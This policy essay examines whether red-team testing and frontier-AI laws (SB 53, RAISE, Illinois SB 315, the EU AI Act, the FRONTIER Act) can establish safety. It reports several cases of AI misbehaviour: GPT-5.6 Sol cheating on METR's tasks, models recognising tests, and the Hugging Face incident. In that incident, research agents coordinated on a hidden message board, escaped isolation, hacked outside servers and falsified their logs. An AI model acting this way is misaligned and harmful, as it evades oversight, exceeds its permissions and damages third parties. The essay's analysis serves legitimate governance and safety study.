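Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of tasks. The chance that it completes n independent tasks without a single failure is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, testers look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

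p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug regulators rely on it when a suspected side effect doesn't appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a seizure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 500.

Kaur (2026) applies the rule to AI in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites in the paper has 2,100. The last column below assumes that people give the model a billion tasks a day.

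| Clean independent trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.7 million |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1.4 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Testers would need more than a trillion trials without a failure to bring the bound below one failure a year. Whether a thousand failures a day is acceptable depends on how harmful each one is, which could range from a rude answer to working instructions for a biological weapon.

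Much smaller tests are enough to detect common failures. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100 has less than a 5% chance of answering 299 prompts without a harmful answer, so a clean result on AdvBench is good evidence against a failure rate that high. But a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of completing AdvBench without a harmful answer, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 95% chance. A company that reports "no harmful outputs" after testing for a rare and catastrophic harm may therefore have learned almost nothing about how likely its model is to cause that harm.

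The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If each template yields 25 variations and the model's answers to them are slightly correlated (0.1), testers need roughly 3.4 times as many prompts, or about ten million trials instead of three million. Testers also have to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before giving weight to a report that it found none.

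Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per trial. Suppose, for illustration, that a team of experts would extract a dangerous answer from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team tries and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed list of prompts might need about 4,400 questions to provide as much evidence. To measure the real percentages, a laboratory would have to test the same team on a model it knows is dangerous and one it knows is acceptable. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build dangerous reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. A law could require laboratories to report these success rates.

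### When use differs from the test

The bound of 3/n on the failure rate holds only for requests like those in the test. Suppose a model fails on one kind of request, which makes up one in ten million of the test prompts but one in a hundred of the requests from real users. It would probably pass three million trials without a failure, yet with a billion user requests a day it would fail ten million times a day.

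Tests differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The benchmarks' designers intended some of this difference, because they wanted to imitate attackers. Nobody knows whether they imitated real attackers well, because there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare with.

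*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a rule for when to stop testing. Testers keep drawing inputs until a calculated upper bound on the chance of a previously unseen failure drops below a chosen threshold. The method controls the risk of stopping too early, which would suit a statute that sets a numerical limit. But the guarantee requires every input to come independently from one fixed distribution, and the inputs change as a new model attracts new users with new purposes.

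OpenAI has gone furthest towards making tests resemble use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed it, removed identifying information, and cut each conversation off just after a user's message. They had the unreleased model write the next reply, and an automated grader counted the bad ones. After release, they ran the same grader on real conversations to check the forecast. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

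When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the categories where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was right 54% of the time, close to chance. The method's largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many.

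An error that large in a forecast of biological weapons assistance would be alarming, though Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to remove. Rare failures are a harder problem. In the paper's example, a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, so a simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Testers also can't learn from old conversations what people will do with an ability that earlier models didn't have.

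### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from an evaluation or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file with a standard name often revealed the tests. Replayed conversations looked much more like real ones, which is a strong argument for using them to test models.

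Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) put the same question to 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*, using 746 records. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. Asking directly probably overestimates how often a model would think of the question by itself, but some models do bring it up unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and in 80% by the end. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting such remarks gives only a lower bound.

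Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of its other runs, but the study found no systematic effect overall. In one run the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct answer, but then carried out the hazardous instruction. Experiments cited by Li and colleagues provide better evidence. Researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, and this changed the models' safety-related behaviour, so recognising a test does affect what at least some models do.

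A model may behave better in a test than in real use because it expects to be graded, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Testers who don't know which of these is happening can't correct for it by adding a safety margin.

A model can also cheat. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. Sol often exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden methods, and METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The result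 depended on how METR counted those attempts:

- Counting them as failures, METR's usual practice, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress. If a statute had set a limit of 100 hours, Sol's legality would have depended on how the test was scored. A legislature could make the rule checkable by specifying the scoring method in advance, but that would not make the figure a better measure of ability.

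### Claims that behaviour cannot settle

METR found Sol's misbehaviour partly reassuring because the model cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and reported it. This suggests the company would also notice something worse. But METR warned that it might worry more about a later model with a cleaner record, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, turn this worry into a general argument. Laws and other official texts increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape control. But testers observe a model's behaviour, and a model that hides an objective throughout the tests behaves the same as one that has none, so testers can't tell them apart. Kaur's arithmetic leads to the same conclusion. If both models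 are equally likely to pass, a pass doesn't change the odds that a model has a hidden objective, however many times the testers repeat the test.

The argument is narrower than the paper's title. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability and can set limits on bias. Their argument also applies only to a model that consistently conceals its objective. If a model revealed its objective in one of every 1,000 tests on average, about 3,000 independent tests would have a 95% chance of exposing it. Sol's open cheating suggests that models in 2026 are closer to this case than to consistent concealment. But nobody knows in advance how often a better deceiver would reveal its objective, and a law meant to last has to allow for one that almost never does.

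The paper also compares the model access needed to verify the claims in 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks with the access outside testers can normally get. None of the seven it examines in detail matches on every claim, and California's law is among the worst. These ratings involve considerable judgement, and the pair checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text. They also point out that a company can satisfy a law with documents and its own assessment while nobody outside can verify the underlying claim. This matters most for the question of whether a rule could make AI safe, because it could happen even if companies fully complied.

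One reply is that aviation and medicine also rely on tests, and developers can combine many kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. No comparable limits exist for a general-purpose model. They recommend that laws separate limits on particular abilities, which tests can support, from claims that a hidden property is absent, which need other evidence.

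### Evidence from inside the model

That other evidence might come from interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, which may represent an objective that the model's outputs don't reveal. Seth and Sankarapu cite a blind exercise in which teams tried to find a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. Teams with interpretability tools did substantially better than a team without access to the model's data.

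They also cite work on linear probes, which are simple formulas that use the numbers inside a model as it runs to estimate whether a property such as deception is present. In realistic scenarios where a model had something to conceal, probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. This is impressive, but the false alarms would make probes hard to use at scale. At a billion responses a day, a probe would raise about ten million false alarms. If one response in a million were deceptive, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real.

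Probes also have to work on kinds of deception that nobody thought to include in the scenarios. Models store more concepts than they have units, so the concepts overlap and are difficult to separate. As a result, a probe may respond to something that merely accompanies deception. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as the strongest objection to their proposal, because the proposal could replace weak behavioural evidence with weak internal evidence that looks more scientific.

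Seth and Sankarapu would require three kinds of evidence to agree. A probe would have to detect the property being tested, an intervention on the model's internals would have to show which parts cause the behaviour, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training would have to show that the mechanism arose during that training. An independent verifier would set minimum scores beforehand and publish the outcome even if the model failed. They consider parts of this procedure feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but they don't consider the full procedure feasible yet for models above 400 billion. Frontier developers therefore could not comply with a law that required the full procedure now. If a trial of the method fails, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to narrow the claims developers must prove.

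### Wider access and monitoring

Auditors with better access can also run better tests. For its work on Sol, METR received a version without the usual guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning, and information about incidents inside OpenAI. This access makes it less likely that a model fails a task because the testers handled it badly. However, OpenAI gave the access voluntarily and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions, but cautions the public against relying on the arrangement as formal oversight. A statute could fix this by giving auditors a right to examine models and publish what they find. Auditors would still be unable to interpret everything they see, and a model can recognise an independent auditor's test as easily as its developer's.

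Monitoring after release has the advantage of observing the model under real conditions. At a billion tasks a day, a failure that occurs once in ten million tasks would happen about 100 times a day, so a good detector would soon find it. OpenAI discovered its 21-fold error this way. Monitoring works well for a fault such as pretending to search the web, which does little harm before the company can correct it. But a failure that could kill thousands of people may do so the first time it happens. Developers also can't monitor copies that other people run from published weights.

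Some monitors try to stop a harmful action before the model completes it. OpenAI uses classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions and halt anything that looks unauthorised. It acknowledges that they will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Such monitors work best when a model's written reasoning reveals its intentions, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intentions. OpenAI does not penalise a model during training for what it writes in its reasoning. METR approves of this, because a penalty could teach the model to hide bad intentions instead of giving them up. A law could make this practice compulsory, and developers could comply today, although an inspector would need access to their training records to check.

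## Would full compliance with today's frontier-AI laws make AI safe?

Three American states have laws on frontier AI. These laws mostly require developers to write a safety plan, follow it, and report on it to the public and the government. None of them requires a particular method of making a model safe, such as not penalising its reasoning during training. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risk, but they largely decide how much risk is acceptable.

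### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the precautions that follow, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. Before releasing a model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

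Under SB 53, frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against whistleblowers whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

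New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, since its revision, copies most of California's law. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements without new legislation. The Act has no section on whistleblowers, and it no longer includes a duty that Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, describes as requiring "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster.

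Illinois's SB 315, adopted in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. According to the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with its framework and transparency duties, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework would keep the risk low.

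Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

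Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. Signatories write a safety framework, state how much of each systemic risk they will accept, and proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. All of them must consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

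| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | From 2027 | From 2028 | Framework under the Code; no general duty to publish it in full |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Yearly outside audit of compliance | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Duty to reduce risk, apart from the developer's own framework | No | No | No | Yes |
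| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also made voluntary promises in a White House accord signed on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). President Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Even if the companies kept every promise, the result would resemble the Illinois audits, in which an outsider checks a company's controls.

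### Who decides how much safety is enough

None of the state laws sets a minimum level of safety. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

Suppose a company published a framework with a single threshold, which a model would cross if it could design and release a new pathogen without human help. The company would test for this once before release, and its own staff would review the result without outside evaluators. A model that gave a trained biologist decisive help could pass. The company could probably comply with SB 53 by following this framework, since it could describe its approach to each subject on California's list. A court would have some room to object, because judges must interpret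 SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and New York requires developers to describe their methods "in detail". But neither law sets a level of risk that a judge could hold the company to.

The European Commission is in a stronger position because the Act itself requires mitigation, so the Commission can reject a framework as inadequate even if the developer follows it perfectly. However, it has no agreed figure for acceptable risk to compare the framework with. Signatories of the Code have to justify the level of risk they accept, and two signatories could justify different levels.

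A company can also weaken its framework and remain in compliance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the earliest frameworks, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change may be defensible, since a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on. If a company made the same change to a framework under SB 53, it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it wouldn't need anyone's approval. It could then legally do what would have been illegal under the old version.

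Companies can make their frameworks stricter too. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules because of the attack on Hugging Face. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, which varied in the risks they covered. They also found little evidence of how well such measures work in practice. OpenAI paused some internal work with Astra, which suggests that a framework can at least change what a company does.

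SB 53 gives these plans legal force, so a company that ignores its published framework now risks a lawsuit as well as bad publicity. This could also tempt companies to promise less, because the attorney general can sue over any specific promise the company breaks. Vague promises are safer for the company but lead to disputes about what it promised. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

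### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, is a useful test of these laws because it caused real harm that OpenAI did not intend. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was training several research models in May and June that it did not plan to release. One of them, called Internal Model 1, later drove most of the attack. OpenAI had cut many of the training environments off from the internet and meant the agents in them to work separately.

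On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a software service they all used. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but those who led the security response in July did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the service caused an outage. Security staff closed some of the holes and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests. It ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to measure what the models could do. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

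The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks about breaking into software. OpenAI's models had never solved any of 198 of these tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers on other companies' systems. From 11 July they broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read that an answer counted only if they reached it in the intended way, although OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

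Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's later technical report shows that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

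### Which duties would OpenAI have broken?

Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force at the time. It did not require a release report on Internal Model 1, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to others.

SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, so the missed warnings could have broken the law if OpenAI had promised to monitor models during tests. Otherwise, SB 53 did not require monitoring. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, but it is unclear whether testing a model counts as internal use. Frameworks only have to address catastrophic risk, so a company could keep all its promises without guarding against an attack that steals a little data and injures nobody. The compulsory part on cybersecurity covers theft of the model's weights or tampering with them, but not protecting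 other companies from the model.

The duty to report incidents is clearer, but it probably did not apply to the attack. All three state laws define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that three of them don't fit the attack because they require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The fourth requires a model to use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this last condition the hardest to meet, since the attack did limited financial damage and no physical harm. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

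California's government reached the same conclusion. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, the vetoed SB 1047, would have covered the attack.

Later evidence strengthens the case that SB 53 covered the attack too. When Arnold and Llerena wrote their analysis in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to prove. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". That supports the claim of increased risk, though a court could still decide either way. This timing is a problem for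 a reporting law, because much of the evidence came from an investigation that ended in late August, long after California's 15-day deadline.

New York's law would lead to the same result on reporting, because it has the same definition. So would Illinois's, although its audits might have helped. An auditor who examined OpenAI's internal controls could have discovered that one team's observations weren't reaching the people in charge of security. But only 60 days passed between the first note on 12 May and the break-in on 11 July, so an annual audit on a random date would have had about a one in six chance of falling between them.

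The European case is the least certain. The AI Act applies to models placed on the European market and exempts research, testing and development before that point, so Internal Model 1 may fall outside it. However, Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and the Code has signatories assess risks before and after release. The Act would apply more clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI offered that model in Europe. Agents based on Sol copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. A regulator could argue that OpenAI failed to mitigate the risk of cyberattacks, and OpenAI could reply that a theft on this scale is not a systemic risk. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so they would probably have to report an attack like this one if the Act covered the model.

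California eventually sued OpenAI under much older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on 16 November, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance by testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit also relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta counts the hack as one of 80 known incidents, while OpenAI objects that he is singling the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. If Bonta wins, laws that apply to any business will have required more care in testing than California's frontier-AI law clearly does.

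### Would obeying every duty have prevented the attack?

Full compliance with today's frontier-AI laws would probably not make AI safe. OpenAI attributes the attack to training that had rewarded some complex cheating, and to agents that rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible and adopted goals from one another. The company's monitoring also failed to catch the agents in time. The state laws don't specifically require developers to address any of these problems. The European duty to mitigate risk is broad enough to include them, but a developer would have had to recognise the danger first, and the Act may not have covered the main model.

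Incident reports would have come too late, because the break-in began on 11 July and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. Reports would have been due by 23 July in New York and Illinois and by 4 August in California. If the activity that staff noticed in late May had counted as an incident, the 72-hour limit would have required a report about six weeks before the break-in. That might have helped, and officials could have asked questions. But none of the three state laws lets the agency that receives a report halt a test, so OpenAI could have carried on.

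A specific duty to monitor models during tests would have had a much better chance. In August, OpenAI asked California for one. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which would require companies to watch models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could break through another company's security and expose its confidential information. Developers could follow such a rule, and inspectors could check compliance by examining monitoring records. It would probably have worked in July, because the agents reasoned openly about what they were doing, and one wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". The rule would offer much less protection against a model that concealed its reasoning.

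### Laws meant to produce information

Defenders of these laws can reply that nobody expected them to make AI safe on their own. The California Legislature wrote in SB 53 that it intended "to create more transparency", and that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. New York's legislature adopted the same sentence. A government that doesn't yet know which precautions work can still require companies to report what goes wrong, much as it could have required dairies to report disease outbreaks before anyone discovered pasteurisation.

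Arnold and Llerena argue that governments need compulsory reports because companies understand the technology far better and may be reluctant to disclose serious failures. Salib adds that when nobody knows the best precautions, flexible duties have the advantage of letting each company choose those that interfere least with its work. He also argues that critics who defeat an imperfect bill are likely to end up with a worse law or none at all. These are good reasons to pass such laws even if full compliance wouldn't make AI safe.

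SB 53 was a poor source of information even about this attack, which the public learned of because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. If SB 53 had required a report, OpenAI could have met the requirement with the date, the reasons the incident qualified, a "short and plain statement" and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI could have left out how hard the test environment was to escape, what staff had noticed beforehand and how quickly they reacted. The law also keeps these reports out of public records, apart from an anonymised yearly summary first due on 1 January 2027.

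METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced a detailed report on OpenAI's terms. They agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated the incident. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, while Fortune (2026) gives the start date as 7 July. Both periods leave out late May, when staff first noticed the agents' activity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

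Better drafting could fix much of this. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or security failures, even if nobody is harmed or the model is unreleased. An agency could investigate and revise the requirements. Companies could report less urgent events periodically, so that staff could deal with the problem first. Arnold and Llerena also warn that if reports are tied to risk assessments and the rules don't specify what an assessment must contain, companies will have a reason to assess less. SB 53 has a version of this weakness, since it requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal use but sets no minimum for one. Developers could comply with all of these changes today.

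Legislators have started to build on the first laws. Illinois took most of its law's text from California's and added audits. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Learning from incidents works only if the early ones are survivable and legislators act before a much worse one. SB 53 became law a year after the veto of SB 1047, and the Illinois audits won't begin until 2028. In early September 2026, the legislators who wrote the three state laws asked the leading laboratories to negotiate an independently verified agreement on the pace of development, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). They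 wanted this agreement in addition to new laws.

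## Could the law simply require that the risk be kept low?

The state transparency laws let each developer decide how much catastrophic risk to accept. A legislature could make that decision itself by ordering developers to keep the risk low and leaving the methods to them. An outcome standard like this needs a definition of "low" and someone to judge whether a developer has met it. It also needs a rule for cases where nobody can tell, which will be common with advanced AI.

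### Reasonable care in SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, contained two duties of this kind. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If a model posed such a risk, the bill would have barred them from releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation.

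Reasonable care is a standard from negligence law. Judges can apply it to drivers because people know roughly how a careful driver behaves. For AI, the bill directed courts to consider, among other things, whether a developer's safety protocol was better or worse than those of companies with similarly powerful models. If every company has the same gap in its precautions, each looks reasonable beside the others, so all of them could take reasonable care and a catastrophe could still happen.

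The ban on release was stricter because it depended on the risk itself, not on how careful the developer had been. But the bill gave no figure for an unreasonable risk, so a developer would have had to guess how much risk a court would allow.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because of which models it covered. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. A legislature could meet both objections by changing the bill's scope, but it would still have to decide what "unreasonable" means.

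### How low is low?

The FRONTIER Act defines its standard without giving a number. Under the July 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives, precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits, and an analyst values each human life at $10 million, close to the figure American agencies use. A catastrophe that killed 10,000 people would cost $100 billion, so the model would pass if the probability of that catastrophe was below 50%. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, so the model would pass only if the probability was below about one in 1.6 million. No sensible verifier would accept a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, so in practice each verifier would apply some stricter limit.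 For extinction, the verdict depends almost entirely on whose probability estimate the verifier believes.

The benefits are also hard to determine. If a rival already sells a similar model, a second one adds little benefit but brings its own risk. The bill treats each model separately, so each developer could claim the full benefit.

A numerical limit would be clearer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a system's risk is unacceptable if it has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The example is an illustration, not a recommendation.

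Any such number has to specify what it applies to, because small risks add up. Suppose each of five developers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and the risks are independent. Over ten years there are 50 chances for something to go wrong, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%

If the risks were perfectly correlated, so that all five developers failed in the same year or not at all, the figure would be about 1%. The actual figure is probably in between, because the companies use similar methods but run separate operations.

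The table repeats the calculation for other levels of risk. Its last column shows how long a clean record would have to be, by the rule of three, to give 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than stated. A developer-year is one developer operating for one year.

| Yearly risk at each of five developers | Chance of a catastrophe within ten years | Clean developer-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39.5% | 300 |
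| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.005% | 3 million |

Five developers would need 600 years without a catastrophe to show from their record alone that each had kept its yearly risk to 1 in 1,000. By then, their systems would be very different from the ones they started with.

A legislature that wanted to keep the industry's total risk below 1 in 1,000 per decade would have to hold each of the five companies to about 1 in 50,000 per year. If five more companies joined, it would have to halve every company's limit. A limit for each model would be even worse, because a company that released ten models a year could take ten times the risk of a company that released one.

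### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act leaves the judging to independent verifiers, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Very large developers, currently about five companies, would each have to hire one. The verifier would assess the company's framework, monitoring and precautions at least every six months, including for models that only the company's own staff use. It would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will correct any faults, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether those corrections are enough. If new information undermined an earlier clean report, the verifier would have seven days to report it.

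Unlike an Illinois auditor, a verifier would have to judge whether the developer's plan is good enough, but the bill doesn't clearly require the developer to act on a bad verdict. Its penalties of up to $1 million a day are for failures such as not hiring a verifier, denying it access or not filing a response. The July text sets no penalty for failing to reach the acceptable level, which the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), describes as "the benchmark for IVO [independent verification organization] assessment". The Under Secretary could fix this by regulation, since the bill lets her specify when corrective action is compulsory. Until she did, a developer could apparently comply in full while its verifier reported twice a year that the risk was too high.

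The licensing rules have a similar weakness. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find every element of a verifier's plan adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. Nobody has a method that could ensure this for a model able to hide its objectives, so a strict Under Secretary might license no one. But developers don't have to hire a verifier until she has licensed one with room for clients, so if no verifier were good enough, they would carry on without one. To prevent this, a legislature would have to bar developers from releasing a model until a licensed verifier approves the release.

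Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, expects competition to improve verifiers. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology, and that a market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" will work better. Competition improves services when customers can see the failures, but the failures that matter here are very rare. A verifier that approved models with a 1 in 100 yearly risk of catastrophe would have a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. One that held them to 1 in 1,000 would have a 99% chance. Hardly anyone could tell from their records which verifier was better, and a developer might prefer the cheaper or more lenient one.

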